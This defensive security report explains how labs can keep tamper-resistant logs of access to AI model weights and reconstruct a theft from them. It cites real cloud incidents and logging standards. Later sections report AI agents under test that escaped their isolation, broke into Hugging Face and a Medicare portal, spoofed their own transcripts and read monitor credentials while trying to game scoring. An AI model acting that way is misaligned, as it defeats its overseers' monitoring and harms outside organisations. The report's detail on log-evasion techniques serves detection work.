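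This removed `MailItemsAccessed` records, the type that later exposed Storm-0558. According to Bienstock, quoted in Computer Weekly, the victim then had no log to confirm which accounts the group had collected mail from, or when. Mandiant called mail collection the most likely activity after the change, while MITRE states in its entry that the group stole emails. Mandiant's wording seems safer, since the log that would have proved the theft no longer existed.

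Turning off advanced auditing left a clue to which mailboxes the group wanted, so Mandiant added a check to its free Azure AD Investigator tool that lists users whose advanced auditing is off. A post on Google Cloud Community still recommended the tool in February 2026. The list would not have helped if the group had switched auditing back on afterwards. The victim would then have had to find a record of the change before that record expired.

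MITRE also describes intruders downgrading a user's licence from E5 to E3. This should hide less activity now that the standard tier includes `MailItemsAccessed`, but an administrator can still exempt individual accounts from mailbox auditing.

A lab's logs of access to its model weights have a similar weakness. An administrator could exempt one user from Data Access logs on Google Cloud, or filter one role out of an AWS trail. Everyone else's records would keep arriving, so a dashboard that only showed whether logs were arriving would look normal.

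### An administrator who investigated his own theft

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* describes how Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer with access to his employer's AWS credentials, downloaded gigabytes of confidential data in December 2020. He altered log retention policies to hide the downloads and changed session file names to make colleagues look responsible.

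Sharp then joined the team dealing with the breach while posing as an anonymous hacker and demanding about $1.9 million from the company. He had hidden his network address with a commercial VPN, a service that relays a customer's traffic. But his home internet connection failed briefly during the theft, which exposed his real address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Sharp evidently didn't hide everything by deleting or relabelling some records, but the company was lucky that his connection failed. Both methods would be much harder for an insider like him if a lab enforced session names and locked its logs. The lab should also send alerts about its logs to at least two people, in case one of them is stealing data.

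Other insiders may think about the logs only after doing the damage. In a case against two brothers in Virginia, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that one of them deleted a government database and about a minute later asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Host logs sent off the machine every few seconds would have been out of his reach by then.

### Using services that nobody logs

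An intruder may not need to tamper with logging if some of it is already off. Brucato and Clark (2026), of the cloud security company Sysdig, describe such a case in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. In November 2025 an intruder found AWS credentials in a public storage bucket and soon gained administrator rights. The intruder then checked whether the victim logged requests to AI models on Bedrock, AWS's service for running them. This logging was off, and the intruder started using the models at the victim's expense.

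The intruder also spread the work across 19 identities and changed network address for every request. An alarm that counts suspicious actions per user or per address could easily miss this, so the lab should also count them across the whole account.

Checking the logging settings leaves a trace, and Brucato and Clark say intruders made the same check in earlier attacks of this kind. Few people at a lab need to read these settings, so a read by an unfamiliar identity is a useful early warning. However, AWS says an EventBridge rule ignores read-only management events such as these unless the customer gives it a special setting. On Google Cloud, the lab needs Data Access logs to see such reads.

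### Actions the provider fails to record

Logs can be missing events even when nobody has tampered with them, because providers sometimes don't record actions that their documentation says they record. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to certain agent settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not produce the events that Microsoft had documented. Datadog reported the problem to Microsoft, and at least one gap remained open when Datadog published its findings.

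An intruder who knows about such a gap can use it without touching the logging settings, so alerts on those settings won't help. The customer can't recover the missing records even after the provider closes the gap. A lab can look for gaps by performing each sensitive action and checking that a record appears. It should repeat this test after the provider changes the service. Until the provider fixes a gap, the lab can withdraw permission for the unrecorded action or look for the action's effects, for example by comparing an agent's settings with a saved copy every hour.

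### Microsoft's missing logs of September 2024

Providers also lose logs by accident. At about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, a bug in one of Microsoft's monitoring programs began to interfere with the upload of log data. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for a different bug in the log collection service triggered the problem.

Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. Two weeks later it introduced a partial workaround of periodically restarting the affected programs or servers. Gaps continued for some services until 3 October, according to the security company Mitiga. Some of the data was unrecoverable. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had solved the problem by rolling back a change and that the loss was unrelated to a security compromise.

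The affected records included Entra ID sign-ins and logs that customers had routed to Azure Monitor through diagnostic settings. A lab on Azure could therefore have lost records of who signed in and, depending on its setup, who read its weights. Help Net Security notes that the Entra ID gaps also affected three of Microsoft's security products, including Sentinel, which customers use to search logs and raise alerts. Comparing the three products might not have revealed the loss, because they all received the same incomplete data.

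If a lab discovers a theft from that period, an investigator can't treat a missing record as evidence that nothing happened. The lab should keep a list of known outages with its archive, so that anyone who searches the logs later knows which periods are unreliable.

### Alerts on changes to logging

The first alarm to set up is an alert whenever somebody changes a logging setting. For a lab on AWS, this should cover:

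- creating, changing, stopping or deleting a trail
- changing which data events the trail records
- deleting flow logs, log groups or the subscriptions that copy logs to the archive
- shortening a retention period
- changing the archive's bucket policy or encryption key.

On Google Cloud, the equivalent alerts cover sinks, log buckets and Data Access settings, including exemptions. For Azure, MITRE ATT&CK's *Cloud Service Disable* (2021) lists the deletion of a diagnostic setting as a sign to look for in the activity log.

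MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Disable or Modify Cloud Logs* (2025) has customers list the roles that may change logging. That list is useful for setting permissions, but the lab shouldn't suppress alerts for those roles, because an intruder would want to use one of them. Logging changes should be rare enough that someone can confirm each one by phone.

Ready-made detection rules need checking before a lab relies on them. Splunk's *AWS Defense Evasion Stop Logging Cloudtrail*, for example, is off by default. When enabled, it runs every hour and searches for events between 10 and 70 minutes old. It does not detect a trail being stopped through the AWS web console, a serious gap because an intruder with a stolen password may well use the console.

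Elastic's *AWS CloudTrail Log Deleted* rule searches only the last six minutes, so it can alert sooner. But CloudTrail takes about five minutes on average to deliver a record, which leaves little margin. If the lab's system searches by event time rather than arrival time, a slightly late record would never trigger the rule.

EventBridge avoids most of this delay, but AWS says it receives API calls through CloudTrail only while a trail is logging. If an intruder stops the only trail, later calls won't trigger alerts. The lab should test whether the call that stops the trail still triggers one.

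One safeguard is a second trail in the management account that records only write events. If an intruder stops one trail, the other can record it. The second trail costs little because it leaves out `Decrypt` and other reads, which make up most of the volume.

AWS's *Impair Defenses* also describes intruders disabling GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, before they do anything else. GuardDuty can report a deleted or changed trail only while it is running. Splunk's *AWS Defense Evasion Impair Security Services* checks for the deletion of GuardDuty detectors and CloudWatch alarms.

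The alert also has to reach someone by a route the intruder doesn't control. If the alert arrives in the lab's own email or chat, an intruder who controls single sign-on could delete it or reply that the change was planned. The lab could instead forward events to a separate account, where a program uses an outside paging service to phone two people. The paging service should have its own logins.

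### Test events

The lab can test its logging by doing something harmless on a schedule and having a program in another account raise an alarm if the record doesn't arrive. Unlike an alert for suspicious activity, this test can also reveal failures that nobody caused, such as Microsoft's bug.

A small job could test logging by reading a file called `logging-test` from the weight bucket every minute. If no record of these reads reaches the archive for 20 minutes, an automated phone call alerts someone. This would reveal a stopped or redirected trail, an unusable key, a broken bucket policy or missing data events, although the alert wouldn't identify which one was the cause.

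Frequent tests matter because a gap in logging can be short. If the job ran every ten minutes, an insider might turn off data events just after one test, copy the weights in 160 seconds, and turn logging back on before the next test. A test every minute would put at least two reads inside that gap, so the program should also check for individual missing reads, even if later ones arrive. At AWS's price for data events, logging a day's 1,440 reads costs less than a cent.

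Frequent tests can also reveal partial losses. If a fault dropped 5 percent of records at random, a single test would have a 95 percent chance of getting through, but the chance that all 60 tests in an hour got through would be only about 5 percent. But real faults may affect only some servers, so the tests could keep succeeding while other records disappear.

The test should resemble the activity whose logging it checks. The lab should run it under every role that can read the weights, because if somebody filtered `weight-reader` out of the trail, a test under a different role would still succeed. Each Region and type of log also needs its own test, since reading a file from S3 doesn't show whether the Lustre changelog or the flow logs are working.

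### Comparing counts

The lab can also compare two systems' counts of the same activity. For example, it can check CloudTrail's file requests against key use and S3's server access logs, and the bytes that training jobs report loading against the bytes in the flow logs.

Daily totals are too coarse to reveal the missing records of one stolen copy. The example lab's 1,000 loads a day generate 238 million events, so those records would be only 0.1 percent of the total. Log delivery is best-effort, so a gap of that size might be normal. The same records would be 2.4 percent of an hour's events and almost 30 percent of the events in five minutes. Comparing each role and each checkpoint separately would make the gap clearer.

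The comparison works best if the two counts come from systems that fail for different reasons and have different administrators. Comparing the training account's copy of each read with the weight storage account's copy would reveal sabotage of one trail, but a failure inside CloudTrail could affect both. Comparing file requests with key use has the same problem, because CloudTrail supplies both counts. A network log or S3's own access logs would be better for detecting such a failure.

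Server access logs can arrive hours late, so this method is unlikely to interrupt a theft. It is more useful for finding a gap before the other evidence expires.

### Restoring the settings automatically

AWS suggests using AWS Config, a service that checks resources against rules, to turn CloudTrail back on after somebody has modified it. This can shorten a gap in the logs from days to minutes, but it can't recover events CloudTrail didn't record in the meantime.

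The repair should restore all of the trail's settings. If an intruder has redirected the trail and then stopped it, a program that only restarts it will send the lab's logs to the intruder. The lab should keep an approved copy of the settings, including the destination, key, Regions, data events and validation, in another account and restore the trail from that copy.

Someone also has to review the change before closing the incident, because the repair could make sabotage look like a brief fault. If the trail is turned off again, the person or program responsible still has access, and the lab should revoke that access before restoring the trail again. An intruder with enough permissions could also disable the repair program, so changes to it need their own alert.

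### When an alarm comes too late

Brucato and Clark describe an intruder who went from stolen credentials to administrator rights in eight minutes. They found signs that a language model had written code for the intruder and made decisions during the attack. The signs included attempts to enter AWS accounts using made-up account numbers.

Suppose an intruder in the example lab starts at noon, works just as fast, and reaches an account that can both read the weights and change the trail. At 12:08 the intruder turns off data event logging and starts copying the weights at 100 gigabits per second. The copy finishes at 12:10:40. The record of the change to the trail reaches the archive at about 12:13. A rule that runs hourly, like Splunk's, would raise an alert at 13:00.

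An intruder with a researcher's credentials might be even faster, because they could read the weights immediately without changing any logging. Even an instant alert would leave less than three minutes for someone to answer the phone, understand the problem and cut off access.

Limiting how fast data can leave gives the lab more time to stop the copying. The table shows how much of the 2 TB model would have been copied out by the time somebody stopped it.

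| Time until the copying stops | At 100 gigabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | All | 375 GB (19%) | 38 GB (2%) |
| 15 minutes | All | 1.1 TB (56%) | 113 GB (6%) |
| 70 minutes | All | All | 525 GB (26%) |

A limit on the lab's outgoing connection applies only to data that passes through it, so a thief with valid credentials could avoid it by downloading the weights directly from S3 or copying them to an outside bucket within AWS. The lab therefore also has to refuse reads from outside its network and block copies to other organizations' accounts.

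Preventing changes to the logging settings matters just as much. AWS recommends that only the logging team's emergency roles be able to stop or delete a trail. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1562.008 Disable or Modify Cloud Logs* lists isolated log environments and separation of duties among the controls against this technique. In Brucato and Clark's case, the intruder tried to enter the victim's management account and failed because the role they tried to use exists only in member accounts. The intruder could not have reached an organization trail run from the management account.

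A lab has the best chance of interrupting a fast intruder before they reach the weights. During those eight minutes, the intruder tried and failed to take on roles with names like `sysadmin`, then replaced the code of an existing program three times to get an administrator's credentials. An alert on either action could have arrived before the intruder used those credentials, but a person would probably have responded too late. The lab could suspend credentials automatically, though this would sometimes lock out an engineer or interrupt a training job by mistake.

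## Reconstructing who copied the weights

At 09:00 UTC on Saturday 3 October 2026, the example lab's daily check of outgoing traffic raises an alert. Between 02:00 and 08:00, a machine at 10.20.3.17 in the research account sent 2.07 TB to 198.51.100.23, an outside address that nobody at the lab recognizes. Copying the lab's 2 TB model in six hours takes about 93 MB (0.74 gigabits) per second, which would fit under an outgoing limit of 1 gigabit per second.

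The lab logs every read of its weights and has left bucket keys off. It also refuses reads from outside its network, so a thief with a stolen role would have had to fetch the files from one of the lab's own machines. The investigator therefore starts with the machine named in the alert.

### From the alert back to the sign-in

The investigator works backwards, using values in each record to find the next one.

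| Record | What it shows | What links it to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Flow log | 10.20.3.17 sent 2.07 TB to 198.51.100.23 | The machine's address and the time |
| S3 data events | About 239,000 `GetObject` requests from 10.20.3.17 under `weight-reader/mchen` | The file names and the session |
| Key use | A `Decrypt` event for each request, with the same file names | The session, and the `accessKeyId` in the matching S3 events |
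| Role assumption | Seven `AssumeRole` events, all from 203.0.113.40, that issued those key IDs to `mchen` | The user name, the address and the session's start time |
| Sign-in | A `ConsoleLogin` by `mchen` from 203.0.113.40 at 01:47 | |

The search by machine address works only if the machine reaches S3 through a private network endpoint. Otherwise, the S3 events may contain a public address that many of the lab's machines share, and the investigator would have to narrow the search by time and role.

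The `accessKeyId` is the public part of a set of temporary credentials. It appears in the response to `AssumeRole` and in every request made with those credentials. The credentials last an hour by default, so a six-hour copy that starts a few minutes after the first `AssumeRole` needs seven sets. An investigator who searched for only one key ID would find at most a sixth of the copy.

The weights are in a different AWS account from the researcher's, so AWS logs each `AssumeRole` request in both accounts. The two copies have the same `sharedEventID`, so the investigator can match them even if several people assumed the role in the same second.

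The thief signed in from 203.0.113.40, but the reads came from 10.20.3.17. A `StartSession` event at 01:55 explains the difference. It shows `mchen` opening a shell on a research machine through Session Manager, and the lab's inventory lists that machine's address as 10.20.3.17.

Together, the records show that somebody used `mchen`'s credentials to copy the checkpoint and send it out, but not that the researcher did it. The investigator should check whether `mchen` has ever signed in from that address before, examine the researcher's laptop, and ask where they were at 01:47. The investigator should also search for other activity from 203.0.113.40, since the thief may have used other accounts or left another way in.

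### Lining up the clocks

The order of events matters, but the logs record time differently. CloudTrail records the second a request finished. A flow record covers up to a minute, with times given in seconds since the start of 1970, so 02:00:00 UTC on 3 October appears as 1790992800. Host logs use the machine's own clock, which may be wrong and which a root user can change.

If the host log shows the copying program starting at 01:54, a minute before the shell opened, a slow host clock is a simpler explanation than a second intruder. The investigator can check this by finding an action recorded in both the host log and CloudTrail, such as one of the lab's regular test reads. If the read appears at 01:49:40 in the host log and 01:55:40 in CloudTrail, the host's clock is six minutes slow, and the program actually started at 02:00.

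Matching even a few actions to exact times can help in a very large investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

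Investigators who overlook time zones can also search the wrong date. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. That was the evening of 18 June in UTC, so a search of UTC logs for 19 June would miss it.

### Whether the copy was complete

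The investigator needs a list of the checkpoint's files and their sizes, preferably one that the training job saved when it wrote the checkpoint. Suppose the list has 1,000 files of 2 GB each. At 8 MiB per request, each file takes 239 requests.

After removing duplicate events and failed requests, the investigator adds up `bytesTransferredOut` for each file. If all 1,000 files appear and each total is at least 2 GB, the thief probably has the whole checkpoint. The investigator needs a total for each file because reading 500 of the files twice would also give 2 TB. Repeated reads of one part of a file could likewise inflate that file's total, and the investigator can't rule this out unless the logs show which part each request fetched. If AWS has left out a file's byte counts, 239 successful requests for it would suggest a full download.

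If 12 files are missing, the thief has 98.8 percent of the checkpoint. The copy may not run without them, but the thief might be able to replace them with files from an older checkpoint.

The flow log can then show how much data left the machine. The total should be slightly more than 2 TB, because packet headers add 3 or 4 percent. If the thief forwarded the files as they arrived, each minute of the log should show about 5.6 GB of weights coming in from S3 and about the same amount going out.

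The thief could have taken the whole model even if the outgoing total was smaller, by compressing the files or storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. Using 4 bits would shrink the model to 500 GB and somewhat reduce its quality. Encryption would hide the contents without changing the size much. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes agents that encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts, and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. If a thief did the same with weights, the names and hashes of the outgoing files would not match any at the lab.

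### With one source missing

The next table repeats the investigation with one kind of record missing each time.

| Missing record | What the lab can no longer conclude | What still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Flow log | That the copy left the machine, or where it went | The S3 events show that the whole checkpoint reached 10.20.3.17; its disk may contain the thief's tools |
| S3 data events | How much of each file the thief received | `Decrypt` events still contain the file names and the session |
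| Key use | That the list of reads is complete | S3 server access logs and usage reports |
| Role assumption | Who obtained the temporary credentials | The session name and source identity in the S3 events, if the lab enforces them |
| Sign-in | How the session began, including any failed attempts before it | The address in the `AssumeRole` events |

Without the flow log, the lab would also have received no alert. It would have had to notice that the reads were unusual, for example because `mchen` had never loaded a full checkpoint on a Saturday before.

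Losing the S3 data events does limited damage here only because bucket keys are off. If bucket keys were on, the lab might know only that somebody with access to its weights had sent out 2.07 TB of unidentified data.

If both the role and sign-in records are missing, the session name may be the only clue to who copied the weights, and it is a poor one unless the lab enforces session names.

The investigator should also find out why a record is missing. If somebody turned off data event logging at 01:50 and turned it on again at 08:05, the management events showing those changes are strong evidence of a planned theft. If the lab never turned it on, the investigator can't infer anything about the thief from the missing records. The same is true if the logs have expired, as Microsoft found when it tried to explain how its signing key was stolen.

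### When an authorised job has already loaded the weights

The thief could instead open a shell in `pretrain-0412`, a training job that loaded the checkpoint the previous evening, and send the weights out from one of its machines. The S3 and key records would then show only the job's normal load, under its own role and session name, just as they would if there had been no theft.

The flow log again shows 2.07 TB leaving, this time from a training machine. The scheduler's records show that `pretrain-0412` was running there, and the Kubernetes audit log shows `mchen` opening a shell in the job at 01:56. If the host sent its process log to another machine before the thief could erase it, the log may show a program opening the checkpoint. The Lustre changelog may have no new entry, because the job already had the files open under the same user.

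In this case, only the machine and the time connect the outgoing data to the weights. The investigator has to consider what else on the machine was large enough to explain the transfer, such as training data or the optimizer's state. A script left on the disk could show what was sent, as could an egress proxy that decrypts traffic, or the receiving server if police seize it.

Large jobs also split a model across many machines. If 16 machines each hold 125 GB, a thief could send each part from its own machine without triggering an alarm set at 500 GB per machine. The lab should therefore add up the traffic to each destination across the whole cluster.

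A relay inside the lab makes it harder to trace who copied a file. OpenAI's test machines were not supposed to reach the internet directly, but they could fetch software from an internal package server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI, agents exploited flaws in this server to make outside requests, and on 12 July they used it to download a private 731 MB file.

If a thief sent weights out through such a server, the training machine's flow log would show a transfer to a trusted internal address. The investigator would have to look for a similar amount of data leaving the server at about the same time. On a busy server, traffic from other jobs could hide the match, so the lab also needs the server's request log, stored where the server's administrators can't change it.

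### Copying shown, possible or excluded

The lab can use three grades to report what it found.

**Copying shown** means that records of access to the weights match records of data leaving, or that somebody has found the stolen copy. The theft through S3 meets this standard. The theft from the training job meets it only if evidence identifies the data that left, such as a host record showing that a program opened the checkpoint and sent it out.

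**Copying possible** means that somebody could have taken the weights and the records aren't enough to determine whether anyone did. The grade covers both a 2.07 TB transfer minutes after an intruder opened a shell and a month of expired logs with no other sign of an intrusion. The first is much more worrying, so the lab should explain its reasons along with the grade.

**Copying excluded** means that the records cover every way the weights could have left and rule out a copy. This finding should be limited to the kinds of copying the records can rule out. Suppose the lab has reliable records of all outgoing traffic, and they show that the machines that held a checkpoint have sent a total of 3 GB to unapproved destinations since the job wrote it. Those records would exclude theft of the whole model over the network, even in the 500 GB version. They wouldn't exclude theft of one 2 GB file,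 or of a disk by somebody at the cloud provider.

"No sign of access" is a weaker statement that may only mean nobody looked in the right place. For it to count as evidence that nobody read the weights, the lab needs:

- a list of every place that held them, including snapshots, local disks and old checkpoints
- a log for each place that would have recorded a read, running for the whole period
- evidence that those logs worked and that nobody altered them, such as test reads and valid digests
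- a search that finds a known read of the same kind.

Listing every place the weights are stored may be the hardest part. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set out to shut down the family of research models behind most of it. By 23 July, its staff had reported that all the workloads were shut down and the weights locked. OpenAI then found another checkpoint from the same family in use and shut it down on 29 July. A search on 23 July for access to the weights could have missed that checkpoint.

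### What the records showed about the Hugging Face attack

None of the AI lab incidents discussed here was a theft of weights, but they show how well labs could reconstruct what their own systems had done. The Hugging Face attack happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared messages through Artifactory, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

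OpenAI had records of the agents' activity before the attack, but the people reading them did not see how serious it was. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken control of Artifactory. They took it offline, preserved its storage and fixed the flaws they had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

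The monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related API calls at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and its alert led to the discovery. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. If a thief had started copying the example lab's model at 93 MB a second when the alert came, they would have had 1.86 TB, or 93 percent of it, by the time responders acted.

During those hours, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but a lab in the same position should still compare the tool's later records with another source.

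OpenAI and Hugging Face then compared their records and discovered that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The credentials suggested a connection, and the account and server name made it much more convincing. A lab that traces its weights to an outside server could ask the server's owner for the same kinds of detail.

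Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted detection first identified the attack. Much of the detail came from the intruders' own logs, which a more careful attacker would have deleted. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it recovered about 17,600 actions from logs that the agent left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs.

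The records were better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. A lab that finds someone used a stolen role to read its weights will rarely have the thief's written reasoning, so it should be cautious about naming a motive.

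### How METR tested whether its records were complete

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is useful to other investigators because it explains how they tested their evidence.

They picked 100 messages at random from the more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board, and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A lab could do the same by picking 100 S3 reads at random and looking for the key use that matches each one. This check would reveal a large gap but would usually miss one as small as one record in 1,000.

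Many transcripts were missing a small part of an agent's activity, partly because a container reset erased recent history. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

Some transcripts were also false in places. Agents had learned to replace part of the system that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained clear evidence of this. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples found were small experiments, but the three researchers could not rule out subtler cases.

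OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may refer to different logs. METR's finding is safer for an investigator to plan around because it includes a specific altered output. A host log has the same weakness as these transcripts if an intruder controls the machine that writes it.

The copy of the message board could also be incomplete, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletions and thought them unlikely, but did not rule them out. An earlier copy in an account the agents couldn't reach would have removed most of this doubt.

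The researchers had so much material that they also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A lab can count reads of its weights with an ordinary database query, and it should do so even if an AI agent writes the summary.

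OpenAI confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled. It found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the replacement, but it doesn't say which records it searched. A complete download log could rule out downloads by other jobs if it was recorded outside Artifactory and the agents couldn't have changed it.

### Breaches that came to light months later

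Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins that went unnoticed even though Anthropic had the transcripts. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

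In those runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic says that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

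The incidents took about a day to find once somebody looked, so the delay of roughly three months was because nobody had checked earlier. A lab with a perfect archive of weight reads could have the same delay if nobody reviewed it. The review covered only cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access, not other runs.

News of the Medicare portal breach took longer to reach the victim. The agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into the portal on 19 June. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Staff opened the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

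In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records". That could be strong evidence that the model didn't access them if the review had a complete transcript of every command the agent sent and every reply it received. But METR found gaps and false entries in other OpenAI transcripts, which is a reason to check this one against the portal's own logs. If the portal kept its logs for only 90 days, Services Australia had six days left to save them when it opened the email.

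## Checking the logging against standards and by test

Published standards cover most of the protections described so far, but they leave the time limits to each organization, and few mention model weights. A lab therefore has to choose its own limits and test whether its logging meets them.

### NIST's controls for protecting logs

NIST, the US agency for technical standards, publishes the most detailed list of requirements, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, better known as SP 800-53. The controls are mandatory for federal agencies and optional for private labs.

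AU-9, the main control on protecting logs, requires an organization to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to alert named people when it detects any of these. "Audit information" includes both records and logging settings, so AU-9 covers an intruder who reduces what is logged as well as one who deletes log files. Seven enhancements to AU-9 add stricter requirements.

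| Enhancement | What it requires | How the example lab compares |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(1) | Write-once media that the hardware enforces, such as recordable discs | Doubtful, because Object Lock is a setting in S3 |
| AU-9(2) | Storage on a physically different system or component | Met for host logs; arguable for S3 logs, because two AWS accounts may share hardware |
| AU-9(3) | Cryptographic protection, such as signed hashes | Met for CloudTrail; other logs need their own signatures |
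| AU-9(4) | Only some administrators may manage logging | Met if the trail, key and archive administrators can't reach the weights |
| AU-9(5) | Two people must approve moving or deleting audit information | Stricter for locked files, which even two people can't delete early |
| AU-9(6) | Read-only access for chosen privileged users | Met if analysts use a separate search copy |
| AU-9(7) | Storage on a different operating system | Hard to show, because AWS runs S3 |

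Not every organization has to adopt the enhancements. Open Security Architecture, a site that republishes the controls, marks separate storage as a requirement for high-impact systems only. Dual authorization is optional even for those systems, though some agencies adopt it. The US Department of Education, for example, added both dual authorization and read-only access, according to the change log of its *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025).

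Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in. AU-9(2), for example, lets the organization decide how often to copy records to the separate system. A lab that copied its host logs once a week could satisfy the wording, but an intruder with root would have up to a week to edit the logs before they were copied. The example lab should fill in the blanks with figures it can test, such as 30 seconds for host logs and 20 minutes for CloudTrail.

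AU-9(5) also has a gap that matters for weights. It requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit information, but it doesn't stop an insider from filtering one role out of a trail alone. The more general control AC-3(2) lets an organization require two approvals for any privileged command it chooses. The lab should apply it to every change to the organization trail.

Another option, set out in AU-5(4), is to shut down a system, or run it with limited functions, if audit logging fails and no alternative is available. The example lab could withdraw the `weight-reader` role automatically when records of its test reads stop reaching the archive. If the lab waits 20 minutes for missing records, the withdrawal would come too late to stop a 160-second copy, but it would limit a slower one. However, anyone who can break log delivery could also halt training, and so could an accidental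 fault like Microsoft's in 2024.

NIST's controls on reviewing logs include comparing them with records of who entered a building. The comparison could show that a researcher was in the office while somebody used their credentials from another city. A minor update to NIST's catalogue in August 2025 added new controls, including one that defines an electronic format for recording security events, which NIST expects to improve incident response.

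### The 2024 guidance from Australia and its partners

*Best practices for event logging and threat detection* is shorter and more practical. The cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with agencies from eight other countries, including the US and Britain, and CISA (2024) announced it on 21 August 2024. It is meant for medium and large organizations, and labs are not required to follow it.

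Guidance from ASD's ACSC supports the basic design of a separate archive. The agency recommends collecting logs centrally in a separate or segmented network, backing them up, and using cryptographic checks in transit and in storage. It also advises separating the system that analysts search from the rest of the organization's IT, and letting only people with a justified need change or delete logs. A lab that uses compliance mode goes further, because no one can change or delete the stored logs until their retention period ends.

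For cloud services, the guidance puts logs for critical systems and data likely to attract intruders first on its list. Model weights clearly belong in this category, although the list doesn't explicitly mention reads of stored files. The guidance also recommends logging both reads and writes of cloud settings, so a lab that logged only write events, AWS's minimum, would not meet this recommendation.

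According to the guidance, time stamps should ideally be accurate to the millisecond. CloudTrail records times only to the second, which is precise enough to trace a copy operation that takes minutes but may not show the order of two calls made in the same second.

The guidance warns that default retention periods are often too short and that an organization can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. The example lab's 30-month retention period is a year longer than that. The guidance also stresses that late logs delay detection, but it sets no limit on how late logs can arrive.

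### RAND's security levels and a draft for the highest one

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND set out five security levels for AI labs. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 should plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

Part of the report concerns air-gapped networks, which are meant to have no connection to outside networks. Many classified networks run automatic tests for data leaving them, and RAND includes these tests in its description of SL4. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the internet occurred about 300 times a year on such networks, so a lab shouldn't assume that a route it closed last month is still closed.

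Later work has focused on SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It adapts NIST's catalogue but covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The draft leaves out NIST's entire family of audit controls, including AU-9. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to take most other controls from existing high-security standards, and plan to map those in later versions.

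The draft does contain a few logging duties. It requires tamper-evident logging of attestation, the process by which an AI chip proves its identity and the software it started with. It also requires logs of everything escorted visitors do in the most secure areas. Two people must approve operations on model weights, and labs must test whether data can escape, at intervals they choose.

Some of the draft's other measures would make logs easier to interpret. The draft places the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves" and bans interactive coding there, which should prevent an intruder from stealing them by opening a shell in a training job. It also uses hardware to limit the enclaves' outgoing bandwidth, so that a thief can't take a whole model in a useful time even if nobody notices.

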